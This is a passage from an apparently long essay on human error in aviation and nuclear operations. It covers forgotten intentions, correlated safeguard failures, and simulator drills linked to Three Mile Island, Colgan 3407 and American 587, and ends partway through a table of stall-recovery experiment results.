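Dismukes and Nowinski (2007), in *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error*, study how people remember to do something later without being prompted. In a sample of airline pilots' confidential reports, 75 described a memory failure clearly enough to classify. In 74 of these, the pilot forgot to carry out an intention, and in the other, the pilot forgot a fact. The imbalance is partly due to reporting bias, because reporting an error protects pilots from prosecution and they are more likely to report errors that could get them into trouble. Even so, expertise seems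 to protect pilots much better against forgetting what they know than against forgetting what they meant to do.

Their explanation is that an intention stays in long-term memory until something brings it to mind. How easily that happens depends on how often and how recently the person has recalled it, plus the boost it gets from whatever the person is attending to at that moment. The boost is weaker if the same cue also brings many other things to mind. The memory with the highest total is the one recalled, and the current task has an advantage because doing it keeps drawing the person's attention to its own cues.

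A habitual step needs no separate intention, but it depends on a prompt. Pilots do not tell themselves before each flight to remember the flaps, because the end of the previous checklist prompts them. If slush on the taxiway makes the crew put off setting the flaps, that prompt passes and nothing in the new setting reminds them. Reports from pilots who landed without clearance show the same pattern. Crews normally switch to the tower's radio frequency as soon as the approach controller tells them to. In 12 of 13 such reports, the controller had told the crew to wait until they were closer to the airport, and the crew never called the tower.

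Interruptions do this in the middle of a task. In an experiment described in the same chapter, Dodhia and Dismukes gave people blocks of questions like those in a US college entrance test. Sometimes a different block suddenly replaced the one on the screen. Participants knew they had to press a key afterwards to return to the unfinished block, but nothing reminded them, and they returned only 48 percent of the time. The experimenters then tried four changes, one at a time.

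| What the experimenters changed | Interrupted blocks resumed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% |
| A four-second reminder to return, as the interruption began | 65% |
| A blank four-second pause, as the interruption began | 65% |
| A message that the interruption had ended | 90% |
| A pause of 8 to 12 seconds with a countdown, after the interruption ended | 88% |

The blank pause helped as much as the written reminder, so people seem to need a moment to register that they are leaving something unfinished. Help at the end of the interruption worked even better. Pilots rarely get either, because a flight attendant with a question wants an answer and the next task is waiting when the conversation ends. The experiment used test questions rather than a practised routine. In a routine, a pilot who returns to the panel can also easily resume at the next familiar step and skip the one before it.

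Such moments are common on real flights. Loukopoulos and colleagues watched 20 flights from the observer's seat, all at one airline, and published preliminary findings on the preparations before departure. Almost every step depended on something outside the pilots' control, such as whether the refuelling had finished or the paperwork had arrived. In an example they compiled from these flights, a gate agent raises a problem with a passenger, a flight attendant brings the final passenger count, and another reports a broken seat, while the captain is working through one memorised sequence. They add that simulator training reproduces the haphazard arrival of paperwork poorly, if at all. This supports the premise about hidden cases in an unexpected way, because training may leave out the interruption rather than the fault.

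Distraction can also make people act on the wrong habit. A crew that always turns to a heading of 300 degrees after leaving a certain airport may one day be told to turn to 330. The pilots must then remember the new heading and stop themselves from levelling the wings at 300. If something distracts them on the way, they make the usual turn. This is the closest cockpit parallel to the swapped keys.

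Doing two jobs at once has a similar effect, even without an interruption. A first officer may have to reprogram the flight computer while also watching where the captain is taxiing. The first officer keeps looking at the screen because it shows the next step, and nothing on it is a prompt to look up. Air traffic controllers face the same problem. At Los Angeles in 1991, a controller told a small airliner to wait on the runway while she dealt with other aircraft, one of which was on the wrong radio frequency. She forgot the waiting airliner and cleared another aircraft to land on the same runway. The two collided, and 34 people died.

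A pilot with sound habits can miss a step in any of these ways, as may have happened at Greeley. None of these studies compared distracted operators with and without an unsafe shortcut, so they cannot show how much a shortcut adds to the risk.

### Stress

In theory, stress makes both problems worse. In *The Limits of Expertise*, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) reviewed 19 US airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. They list stress among the recurring factors because acute stress narrows attention and reduces how much a person can hold in mind, which makes it harder for a pilot to remember an unfinished task.

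Stress may also make people rely more on habits and less on goals. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite the psychologists Schwabe and Wolf, who hold that stress impairs the mental resources needed for goal-directed action and promotes habit learning. In experiments, people put under stress adapted less well when a reward lost its value. But de Wit and colleagues point out that these tests cannot show whether habits grew stronger or deliberate control grew weaker. For an operator, the result would be the same in the short run. The difference matters for prevention because retraining might weaken a habit but would do little for control that fails under pressure.

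Other results give the idea less support. One team repeated the snack experiment inside a brain scanner, which many people find stressful, and longer training still made no difference. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested Málaga students and did not replicate an earlier finding that people who report more stress behave more habitually. But their questionnaires mostly measured long-term worry and strain, and a generally calm person may still react badly to a sudden alarm.

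### Why two safeguards fail together

Aviation backs up a pilot's memory with a checklist and a second pilot. Yet crews took off without setting the flaps in two major accidents in the 1980s, and in 1996 an airliner landed at Houston with its wheels up because the crew had not set the hydraulic pumps to high. Dismukes and Nowinski observe that people can also forget to use the safeguards against forgetting.

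A second illustration, again with invented figures, shows how much this matters. Suppose that two safeguards each fail 0.5 percent of the time in normal conditions and 10 percent of the time when the crew is distracted, and that the crew is distracted 5 percent of the time. Averaged over all conditions, each safeguard fails

0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00975,

or just under 1 percent of the time. Someone who assumed that the failures were independent would multiply this figure by itself and expect both safeguards to fail together about once in 10,500 occasions. But the same distraction affects both. The real rate is

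0.95 × 0.005² + 0.05 × 0.10² ≈ 0.00052,

or about once in 1,900 occasions. That is 5.5 times what independence predicts, and about 95 percent of the joint failures happen in the 5 percent of the time when the crew is distracted.

An airline that tested its safeguards only on undistracted crews would make a much less accurate estimate. It would see each safeguard fail 0.5 percent of the time and expect both to fail together once in 40,000 occasions, about 21 times too rarely. Even the figure of one in 1,900 may be optimistic, because it assumes that within each condition one failure does not make the other more likely. If a pilot skips a step expecting the checklist to catch it, then rushes the checklist assuming the step was done, both safeguards will fail together more often than that.

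Replacing one of the safeguards with a device that distraction cannot affect would bring the rate back to one in 10,500, even if the device failed as often on average as the safeguard it replaced. Adding another person or list helps less if the same interruption affects all of them.

### When drilled habits protect

Pilots and instructors can fairly reply that a drilled habit may be the only thing that still works under stress. Ranaudo, whose engine began to surge just after takeoff, credited his survival to a reaction he did not have to think about. The accident record partly supports this view. In nearly two-thirds of the 19 accidents that Dismukes and colleagues reviewed, the crew faced a situation that called for a rapid response. These situations were rare and surprising and left too little time to think, so the response had to be automatic. On this reading, some of those crews had too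 few drilled habits.

Laboratory evidence partly supports this. In the maze task, participants who had practised the first set of keys 600 times made relatively fewer slips when that set applied and relatively more when it did not. In the four-day experiment, people produced accurate responses about 0.15 seconds sooner for letters whose keys had stayed the same than for those whose keys had been swapped.

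Whether a drilled response fits the situation depends largely on the cue. An engine surge is noticeable and rare on ordinary flights, so a pilot who has drilled the response to it will rarely respond that way at the wrong time. A wrong response is more likely when one cue can mean two things. In 1992, a false stall warning went off at New York's Kennedy airport just after the pilot had raised the nose for takeoff. Treating it as a real stall would have meant responding to a problem the aircraft did not have. An unsafe shortcut always has an ambiguous cue like this, and drill cannot teach a person to respond differently to two situations that look the same.

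Operators can, however, drill the check itself until they look at the lights as readily as they move the lever. That habit would help if a light stayed dark, as long as the cue for the check still occurred. The crews who landed without clearance also had a sound habit, but it failed when a controller asked them to call a few miles later than usual.

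## Simulator drills that taught the wrong response

An operator who practises a check until it is automatic still depends on the people who designed the drill. Before 1979, operators at one US nuclear plant trained on a simulator that could not reproduce one kind of leak. Some airline training programmes graded stall recovery by how little height the pilot lost. American Airlines taught its pilots about wake turbulence, the rough air behind another aircraft, with an exercise much more violent than real wake turbulence. People have linked each of these drills to a fatal or very costly accident, but investigators' findings support some of those links much better than others.

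### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania cooled its reactor with water kept at about 150 times atmospheric pressure so that it wouldn't boil in the hot core. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the cooling loop, was normally about half full of water, with steam above. Steam compresses easily, so it cushioned changes in the water's volume. If water filled the tank, which operators call "going solid", the cushion was gone and a small change in temperature could strain the pipes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the operators' training emphasised never letting this happen.

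The rule also seemed right because operators judged the amount of water in the core from the level in the pressurizer, since no instrument measured it directly. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, explains that the manuals and the training treated an adequate pressurizer level as proof that water covered the core. Operators also learned that level and pressure rise and fall together, which is true while the loop is sealed because extra water compresses the steam.

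The water level in the pressurizer stops being a reliable guide to how much water is in the loop if the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. Steam escapes, the pressure drops, and the water in the core begins to boil. The bubbles push water along the pipe into the pressurizer, so the level rises while the loop as a whole is emptying. An operator who goes by the level alone will think there is too much water when there is too little. Comparing pressure with temperature would reveal the mistake, because together they show whether the water is boiling. Going by level alone was therefore an unsafe shortcut, because it worked except when the leak was in one particular place, and the level gauge could not show where a leak was.

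In its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979), the Kemeny Commission found that the simulator, which belonged to the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, could not show the level rising while the pressure fell. Its drills also left out accidents with more than one failure. However long trainees practised, they would always see the two readings agree, much as Luchins's practice problems could always be solved with the same formula.

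Some accounts go further and say the simulator stopped when the pressurizer filled, ending the exercise and failing the trainee. Devanney says this, citing page 104 of the Rogovin report, from the inquiry that the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led for the NRC. The Kemeny Commission describes only the narrower limitation. The stronger version is plausible, but the only source for it here is a blogger's paraphrase, and the argument does not depend on it. If it is correct, trainees never practised the choice that mattered, between a full pressurizer and an uncovered core, because the exercise treated a full pressurizer as the worst thing that could happen.

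The leak that the simulator could not show had already happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a nearly identical reactor. On 24 September 1977, its pressurizer's relief valve opened to let off pressure and then failed to close. About three minutes into the event, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the loop. The level rose, and at six minutes the operators switched the pumps off. Pressure kept falling while the level stayed high, a combination none of them had seen on the simulator. At about ten minutes the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, realised that the water in the core must be boiling. At 23 minutes he heard that pressure was rising in the building around the reactor, worked out where the leak was, and ordered the crew to close a second valve behind the first.

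Devanney says the crew left the emergency pumps off even then, although running them would have made the shutdown quicker and safer. The reactor had been at only 9 percent power, and the fuel did not seriously overheat. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan later gave his own account of the event and how it resembled the one in Pennsylvania.

In November 1977, Babcock & Wilcox engineer Joe Kelly suggested that the company warn its other customers. Devanney reports that a colleague in the division responsible for operator training replied that the Davis-Besse crew had done the right thing, since everything had turned out fine. In February 1978 a more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, warned that had the plant been at full power, the core would quite possibly have been uncovered, and he proposed new wording for the instructions. The Kemeny Commission established that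 Dunn's warning came 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island and led to no new instructions. The owner of Davis-Besse did change its own emergency procedure, telling operators to make sure the pressurizer was not leaking before they stopped the pumps.

Others had seen the problem before Dunn. A Belgian engineer described the combination of high level and low pressure to US regulators in 1971, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US power utility, worked it out again in 1977. Bainbridge's point that nobody can simulate an unknown fault does not apply here, because engineers knew about this fault and could have programmed it into the simulator.

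At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer and tried to keep the loop from overfilling. They turned off one of the pumps that had started automatically and drained more water from the loop. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the loop was losing 700 gallons a minute through the valve and more than 100 through the drain line, while 50 gallons a minute were coming in. More than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak. By then much of the core had lost its water, and the damage to the reactor was severe.

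The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It found that the training was "greatly deficient" for serious accidents, though perhaps adequate for normal running, and that operators could read the relevant procedures as telling them to do what they did. It attributed the gap in the drills to regulators and industry concentrating on the sudden break of a huge pipe, which equipment must deal with automatically because no person could react in time. They had neglected small leaks, which develop slowly and leave more of the response to people.

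The plant's training met the NRC's standard, and its licence candidates scored above the national average in both the written examinations and the operating tests. These figures describe the plant's candidates in general, not the operators on shift that morning. A candidate could also fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the overall average. Even so, it is hard to blame the accident on operators failing to learn what they were taught, because a conscientious student would have learned the false rule along with the true ones.

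The control room also made the leak hard to find. Nothing there showed directly whether the valve had closed. A shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. Inspectors found many instruments out of calibration, and operators testified that one of the maintenance tags hanging on the panel had covered something they needed to see.

In 1974 a relief valve stuck open at Switzerland's Beznau plant, which a different company had supplied, and the operators worked out what had happened in about three minutes. A comment under Devanney's post, also citing the Rogovin report, attributes this to a control-room indicator that showed the valve's position. If that is right, the operators at Three Mile Island might have recognised the leak in time with the same training and that one extra instrument. But the Beznau crew may also have been trained differently,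 so the comparison can't show whether training or instruments made the difference. Davis-Besse can't show this either, because the crew there had the misleading training and also lacked the indicator. It does make it unlikely that a few weak individuals were the cause, since a different crew made the same mistake there 18 months before Three Mile Island.

Three Mile Island is strong evidence that training can reward a wrong action and hide the case in which it fails, but it is weaker evidence about habit. The slips that Hardwick and colleagues measured came mostly under severe time pressure, whereas these operators had more than two hours. They seem to have reasoned from a false belief about what the level meant, which makes this negative training in the strict sense. The Davis-Besse crew's reluctance to restart the pumps looks a little more like an entrenched response, because Derivan knew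 about the leak by then, but caution would also explain it. According to the NRC's record of the work, the agency set new simulator requirements in April 1981 under an action plan that followed the accident.

### Stall recovery and the altitude score

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. To recover, the pilot has to reduce that angle, usually by lowering the nose, and the aircraft loses height. For years airline pilots practised the stage just before a stall. They slowed the aircraft until a warning went off, often a stick shaker that rattles the control column, and then recovered with full power and as little loss of height as possible. The FAA's test standard for airline pilots specified "minimal loss of altitude".

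There were sensible reasons for teaching pilots to lose as little height as possible. A pilot who gets a stall warning on the way in to land may be only a few hundred feet up. At the first warning the wing is still producing lift, so adding power is often enough to recover with little change in height. Height loss is also easy to grade, because an examiner can read it off an instrument.

*Possible Misinterpretation of the Practical Test Standards (PTS) Language* (2010), an FAA safety alert to airlines, reported the findings of a survey of stall training. Some programmes stressed holding altitude throughout the recovery, while others had set an arbitrary limit in feet. The FAA had meant its wording on altitude loss to allow for the aircraft's weight, its bank, the height at which the manoeuvre began and other conditions. It reminded airlines that reducing the angle of attack will probably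 mean losing some height. Under a fixed limit, a pilot who promptly lowered the nose could therefore get a worse mark than one who held it up and waited for the engines to take effect. The alert doesn't give the number of programmes that misread the wording, so it doesn't show how common the mistake was.

Pilots could pass every drill by holding the nose up and adding power, because each drill ended after the stall warning but before the wing had stalled. Once the wing has stalled, power alone may not save the aircraft. The FAA's later guidance describes the old exercises as requiring "precise entry and recovery procedures", so pilots also knew that a warning was coming and what they would do about it.

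People most often connect this training with the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407. On the night of 12 February 2009, the twin-engine turboprop stalled while approaching Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing 50 people. During the climb, the captain had turned on a switch for icing conditions, according to an NTSB letter to the FAA. The switch makes the stall warning go off at a higher speed, since ice can make a wing stall sooner. But the crew flew the approach at a speed chosen for a wing without ice. The stick shaker, which warns of a stall, went off while the aircraft was still 20 knots above its actual stall speed of 111 knots, according to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*.

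The captain pulled the nose up. That used up the remaining margin almost at once, because a wing that has to pull an aircraft upwards stalls at a higher speed than one that only has to hold it level. If n is the force on the wing as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, then

stall speed at n = stall speed in level flight × √n.

The FAA gives the captain's pull as 1.4 times the weight, so the new stall speed was roughly

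111 × √1.4 ≈ 131 knots,

which is about the speed at which the warning had sounded. A safety device called a stick pusher then tried three times to lower the nose, and each time the captain pulled against it.

The NTSB concluded that the pilot's response to the stick shaker "should have been automatic", and that his actions were "inconsistent with his training" and consistent instead with startle and confusion. It added that he had not recognised the pusher's action as a proper step in recovering from a stall. The NTSB gave his inappropriate response as the probable cause and named four contributing factors, none of which was stall training, though its *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) discusses stall training as a safety issue raised by the accident. It did not find that the altitude score led him to pull, although a pilot who had learned to protect height might well do so.

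The four contributing factors explain how the crew got into trouble. Neither pilot noticed the speed falling towards the warning range on the display, they broke the rule against unrelated conversation at busy stages of a flight, the captain managed the flight poorly, and the airline had inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing. The FAA's account adds that nothing on the approach checklist reminded the crew to check the icing switch, and that investigators thought the captain's history of failures in training might have played a role. If anything, Colgan 3407 suggests that the correct response had been drilled too little, since it should have been automatic and the crew never made it.

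The case for reform therefore does not depend on Colgan. The FAA's *Stall and Stick Pusher Training* (2012) reported that a review of accidents had shown pilots' wrong reactions to the first sign of a stall to be a growing cause of lost control. It told examiners to grade recovery by whether the pilot recognised the stall promptly, followed the recovery procedure correctly and kept the aircraft within its limits, rather than by loss of altitude. Reducing the angle of attack now took priority over engine power. The FAA also wanted realistic scenarios, including stalls that begin with the autopilot on, and it warned instructors that some pilots might need to unlearn the recovery they already knew. That warning is a precaution rather than a measured finding, and it is the closest the FAA comes to calling the old response entrenched.

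The revised guidance, FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015), also covered full stalls, which Congress had required airlines to teach. Since March 2019, every US airline pilot has had to practise recovering from a full stall in a simulator, with an instructor's guidance. Nobody grades this exercise, so pilots have no score to aim for. The FAA asks airlines to evaluate a simulator carefully before they use it for full stalls, because pilots could learn a new mistake in place of the old one if it behaves wrongly beyond the first stall warning.

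The 2015 guidance shows how hard it is to include every part of a real emergency in a drill. Some airliners have computers that prevent stalls, so their pilots will normally meet one only after those protections have failed, probably with several alerts showing. For basic practice, the FAA tells instructors to switch the protections off and clear the alerts before the exercise starts. This lets pilots learn the movement without confusion, but it removes the distraction they would face in a real stall. The FAA tries to make up for this later in the course with surprise and more realistic scenarios. Controlled experiments, such as the one by Landman and colleagues, are needed to test whether pilots trained this way do better in an unexpected stall.

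### American Airlines flight 587

In the 1990s several airliners crashed after rolling or pitching out of control, and airlines began to train pilots to recover from such upsets. American Airlines called its course the Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program. In one simulator exercise, the wake of a large jet ahead rolled the aircraft into a very steep bank, and the pilots had to level the wings. The course taught them that the rudder, a hinged panel on the tail fin controlled by foot pedals, could help when the roll controls on the wings were not enough.

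Instructors had good reason to teach this, because the roll controls on the wings become less effective near a stall, and the rudder may then be the only way to stop a roll. The exercise also included surprise, which the FAA would later recommend.

The programmers had reduced the effect of the pilot's controls for the first part of the roll so that everyone would reach the steep bank. If a pilot reacted early and gently, the aircraft kept rolling. Real wake turbulence seldom rolls a large airliner like this. The simulator also could not break, so it did not show pilots that pushing the pedals too hard can break a tail fin. In August 1997 the FAA, Airbus and Boeing wrote jointly to American that the course overemphasized the rudder, and that simulators could mislead pilots when used outside the conditions for which engineers had flight data. American replied that it taught pilots to use the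 rudder in coordination with the other controls.

On 12 November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300-600 took off from New York's Kennedy airport behind a Boeing 747 and flew into its wake. The first officer, who was flying, turned the control wheel sharply and pushed the rudder pedals back and forth several times in about seven seconds. The aircraft swung further with each reversal until the tail fin broke off. All 260 people on board died, along with five on the ground.

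In its 2004 report on the accident, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the separation of the fin under loads beyond its design strength, which the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" pedal movements had created. It named the design of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of American's course as contributing factors. The NTSB found that the exercise "could have" given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wake turbulence does, led him to associate it with aggressive recovery, and taught him ways of using the controls that would have surprising results in a real aircraft, but it did not find that the exercise had done so.

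Some direct evidence supports the link. A captain who had flown with the same first officer on a Boeing 727 in 1997 told investigators that the first officer had worked the rudder pedals aggressively in another aircraft's wake. When the captain questioned this, the first officer answered that the course had taught him to do it. This supports the claim more directly than anything from Three Mile Island, because it describes the same rapid response to the same cue years before the accident. But it is one colleague's recollection, given after the crash. The first officer might also have used the controls aggressively before the course, in which case he may have understood it as confirming what he already believed. Thousands of American's pilots took the course, and very few are known to have reacted like this.

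The aircraft's design is a serious rival explanation. On the A300-600, the distance the pedals can move shrinks as the aircraft flies faster. At flight 587's speed, moving a pedal little more than an inch gave all the rudder available, and the NTSB found that the type had the lightest pedal forces of the airliners it compared. A pilot who meant to push moderately could easily apply full rudder, feel the aircraft lurch, and push the other way to correct it. The NTSB also found that many pilots wrongly believed that below a certain speed no movement of the controls could damage the aircraft. That belief was common across the industry, so pilots could have held it without American's exercise.

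American rejected the criticism of its training. It argued that it had never taught pilots to push the pedals back and forth, that the sensitive rudder was mainly to blame, and that Airbus had known about the danger and had not properly warned airlines. Airbus blamed the training. Both companies had a lot of money at stake, which is a reason to give more weight to the NTSB's finding that the rudder and the training both contributed. American's first point is fair, since a single push to stop a roll is different from a series of reversals. But the NTSB was concerned that the exercise might have taught pilots to expect a violent roll and respond aggressively, and a pilot can learn that without being taught to reverse the pedals.

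### Telling the faults apart

If an airline or power company suspects that its training teaches the wrong response, it needs to know which fault to look for, because each fault requires a different fix.

| Fault in the training | Case | How to detect it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator cannot show the failure | Three Mile Island | Compare the simulator with engineers' analyses and with incidents at similar plants | Program the missing case and present it without notice |
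| The score rewards a stand-in for the right action | Stall recovery | See whether a trainee can pass while leaving out the essential step | Grade the step itself |
| The scenario exaggerates the danger | American 587 | Compare the exercise with recordings from real flights | Match the recorded strength and leave the trainee's controls working |

Fixing one fault in training can leave another in place or make it worse. A perfect simulator would not have helped a pilot whose examiner still deducted marks for every foot of height lost. Stricter examiners at Three Mile Island would only have made operators more determined to keep the pressurizer from filling. An instructor who wants to surprise trainees, as the FAA now advises, may make the surprise more extreme than anything they will meet at work. Trainees then learn to overreact, which is the fault the NTSB suspected in American Airlines'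 course.

Trainees are unlikely to notice these faults, because the drill is usually their only experience of the emergency. Their instructors may not notice them either. The Kemeny Commission found that the people who ran the courses at Babcock & Wilcox had little contact with the reactor designers and made up the content entirely on their own, without a formal syllabus. Engineers elsewhere in the company understood the stuck valve well enough to write new instructions for it, but the operators never received them.

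## What experiments show about drills

Accident investigators cannot test whether a crew that crashed would have survived with different training. Experimenters can come closer by training similar people in two ways and then giving both groups the same emergency. *Lessons learnt and lessons missed from flight simulation* explains what such a comparison measures. If 5 hours in a simulator save a student 2 hours in the air, each simulator hour replaces 0.4 of a flying hour. With a poor simulator or poor teaching, the same 5 hours might leave the student needing 10 extra hours in the air, so that each simulator hour adds 2 flying hours. Researchers need a second group that trained only in the aircraft to tell which has happened.

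Experiments on emergency drills rarely include an untrained group, because all airline pilots have already had such training. Most compare two kinds of drill, or put the same pilots through an expected and an unexpected emergency. They can show that one drill works better than another, but not that the worse drill did more harm than no drill. The accident record is a poor substitute for a comparison with untrained pilots. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, a 2025 study, attributes the fall in fatal accidents from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years partly to training, but aircraft and air traffic control also improved over that time.

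### When the emergency looks different

In 2013 Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a test of how well routine drills prepare pilots for emergencies that differ from the drill. They gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots three emergencies that airline pilots regularly practise. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* lists them: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies happened as they had in training. When the same emergencies happened in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

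Casner's explanation is that people in a drill "know exactly what's coming and when". Geven adds that they therefore never practise recognising the many forms an emergency can take.

This is good evidence for the premise that training hides the cases in which a way of working fails. A pilot who already knows what is wrong can pass the routine drill without working it out. The same result is weaker evidence that drills entrench a wrong response. Casner and his colleagues found that pilots' responses to the unexpected events varied greatly. If the pilots had shared an entrenched response, they should have made similar mistakes.

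The unexpected emergencies may also have been harder, since they took a different form. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman, Groen and colleagues also note that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman's team avoided both problems by giving 20 airline pilots exactly the same stall twice and asking them how surprised they were.

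The pilots first practised recovering from eight unusual situations, and repeated the last one until they got it right. They then faced two test stalls. They knew that one would come as they crossed a landmark. Before the other, they believed that they were about to judge how well the simulator reproduced in-flight illusions of motion. The experimenters asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttles, and started the stall while they were looking at it. Some pilots had the surprise stall first and others had it second. The pilots had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, although they had only just practised it.

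Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, reports that about three quarters of the surprised pilots followed the procedure, and that the pilots still recovered without losing much height. Kinney also objects that the sickness rating distracted them, so distraction rather than surprise could explain the result. This objection matters less here because the claim concerns both distraction and surprise. However, the claim predicts that pilots would carry out a wrong drill, and the experiment shows them failing to carry out a correct one.

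Kinney's own experiments give another reason to doubt that habit was to blame. University students and general aviation pilots flew a simulator through engine failures and stalls, some expected and some not. They performed worse in the unexpected events, but novices, pilots with some experience and commercial pilots did not differ significantly in performance. If years of drill had entrenched responses that fail when pilots are surprised, the commercial pilots should have been affected most. Pilots' eye movements suggested that they did not recognise the unexpected stall, and that their attention narrowed to a few things in the unexpected engine failure.

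EASA, the European aviation regulator, warns that startled pilots may discard well-learned procedures for "the first thing that comes to mind". In the experiments on habit, the first response to come to mind was usually the most practised one. These pilots had practised the right response, so it should have come first, but it did not. A likely reason is that they had learned to produce it when an instructor announced a stall, and nobody announced one in the surprise test.

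*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) supports the premise that surprise or distraction removes deliberate thought. Pilots handled simulated emergencies while also responding to sounds. The more an event startled them, the more slowly they responded to the sounds. The pattern did not hold when the researchers compared whole scenarios, probably because some scenarios required more work than others whether or not they startled anyone.

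A drill can also help at such moments. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by Gillen in which crews learned a short series of callouts to use after a startling event. They put the nose on the horizon, set the power to 80 percent, levelled the wings and then analysed what was wrong. In one test, a landing-gear warning interrupted an approach to Newark when fuel was limited. In the other, ice blocked the speed sensors at high altitude, the automatic flight system failed and a stall warning appeared briefly. Crews who had learned the callouts did better than those who had not. The first three steps are safe in most situations, so the pilots could begin them before recognising the fault, and the steps gave them time to think about it.

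### Why harder practice can teach more

Varied practice can make a large difference. In a simulator at Delft, 20 airline pilots practised handling failures in a light aircraft with two propellers. If one engine loses power, the other swings the nose and rolls the aircraft towards the weaker engine. The pilot keeps the aircraft straight with the rudder and roll controls, but these become less effective as it slows. Below about 80 knots, they cannot counter full power from the good engine, so the pilot has to land at a higher speed or reduce that engine's power.

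Every pilot flew 14 practice runs in about half an hour. Ten of them knew beforehand what would fail, and repeated each kind of failure several times before moving on to the next. At the start of each pair of runs, the other ten knew only that something would fail. For them, the kind of failure, its timing, the side of the aircraft it affected and the wind all kept changing. During practice, these pilots took longer to identify what had gone wrong.

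All 20 then took off from an airport they had not used before. The right engine faded to 40 percent power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, but only two of the ten whose practice had been predictable did. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four landed elsewhere and four lost control. As the pilots slowed to 80 knots near the end, the good engine was at 19 percent of full throttle on average in the unpredictable group, compared with 56 percent in the predictable group. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they lost control of the roll, which made the roll worse. Pilots usually add power when they are flying too slowly, so habit may have misled these three, but the experiment did not test this.

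The varied group had no reliable advantage in another surprise test, in which the speed display gradually began to read too low. They took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem, compared with 136 seconds for the others. Varied practice therefore seems to have taught them how power and speed affect control, rather than how to cope with surprises in general. The groups were small, the test came soon after practice, and there was no untrained group, so the experiment does not show that predictable practice made anyone worse.

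Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, explain why practice that looks worse can teach more. Performance during practice depends on both lasting learning and temporary help, such as having just done the same task. An instructor watching practice can't separate the two, and can measure what the trainee has learned only with a later test, after the temporary help is gone.

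In one experiment, people saw a name once and then tried to recall it three times. When the three attempts came back to back, people were right about 95 percent of the time in practice but remembered 33 percent of the names half an hour later. When four or five other items came between attempts, they were right 43 percent of the time in practice but remembered 41 percent later. Gradually lengthening the gaps raised later recall to 48 percent. People who repeat a name immediately can do so without retrieving it from long-term memory, so they may get no practice at the retrieval they will need later.

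Varied practice can also help people perform in conditions they haven't practised. In another experiment, people pressed a button when a moving object reached a target. Those who practised at one speed were off by 38 milliseconds on average, and those who practised at four speeds were off by 52, but the four-speed group was more accurate at speeds neither group had practised. Eight-year-olds who had thrown beanbags at targets two and four feet away were better at hitting a target three feet away than children who had practised only at three feet. Schmidt and Bjork suggest that people learn from varied practice how to adjust what they do when the task changes.

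Constant correction can also hide a lack of learning. People learning an arm movement made smaller errors in practice if they were shown their results after every attempt. Two days later, without feedback, the most accurate were those who had been shown their results only once every 15 attempts. People may come to rely on frequent feedback as part of the task, or it may stop them from learning to notice their own errors. A trainee whose instructor points out every missed check could therefore look careful in the simulator but miss checks on the job without noticing.

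But harder practice is not always better. Beginners with very little practice remember more if they repeat one task at a time. In one experiment, people given extra mental tasks during practice performed worse both then and later. Schmidt and Bjork conclude that a difficulty helps when it makes trainees practice the mental work that the real task requires. Merely distracting them may teach them nothing. For example, a pilot who must one day notice a dark landing-gear light needs practice in which the light is sometimes dark.

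Trainers have little chance to discover this. They see trainees during the course but seldom months later, and employers may judge trainers by how well trainees do on the course. Trainees' preferences can also mislead trainers, since people learning to use a keyboard preferred the practice schedule that taught them least. In the retrospective *Being Suspicious of the Sense of Ease*, Bjork names two assumptions that mislead trainers. They are that the best methods improve performance during training, and that training must match the later situation in detail. The results from the children with beanbags contradict the second assumption.

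### A direct test of negative training

None of these experiments had people practise a wrong action to see whether they would repeat it. The stall study by Landman and colleagues comes closest. Its 40 airline pilots averaged about 8,400 hours on medium and large jets, and each flew 12 recoveries in half an hour. One group slowed the aircraft until it reached a set point and then recovered. That point was the first low-speed alert in four exercises, the stick shaker in four, and a stall with the aircraft rolled 45 degrees in the other four. The other group started each exercise from a frozen simulation and had to recover as soon as it began to move.

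Both groups flew an announced stall before training and a surprise one afterwards. In the surprise test, a gust stalled the aircraft during a climb while the pilots were changing an autopilot setting. The table shows each group's average before training and in the surprise test. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large between the groups' changes if the training method had no effect.

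| Measure | Flew past the alarms | Responded at once | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time, in seconds | 1.38, then 2.36 | 1.13, then 2.49 | 0.212 |
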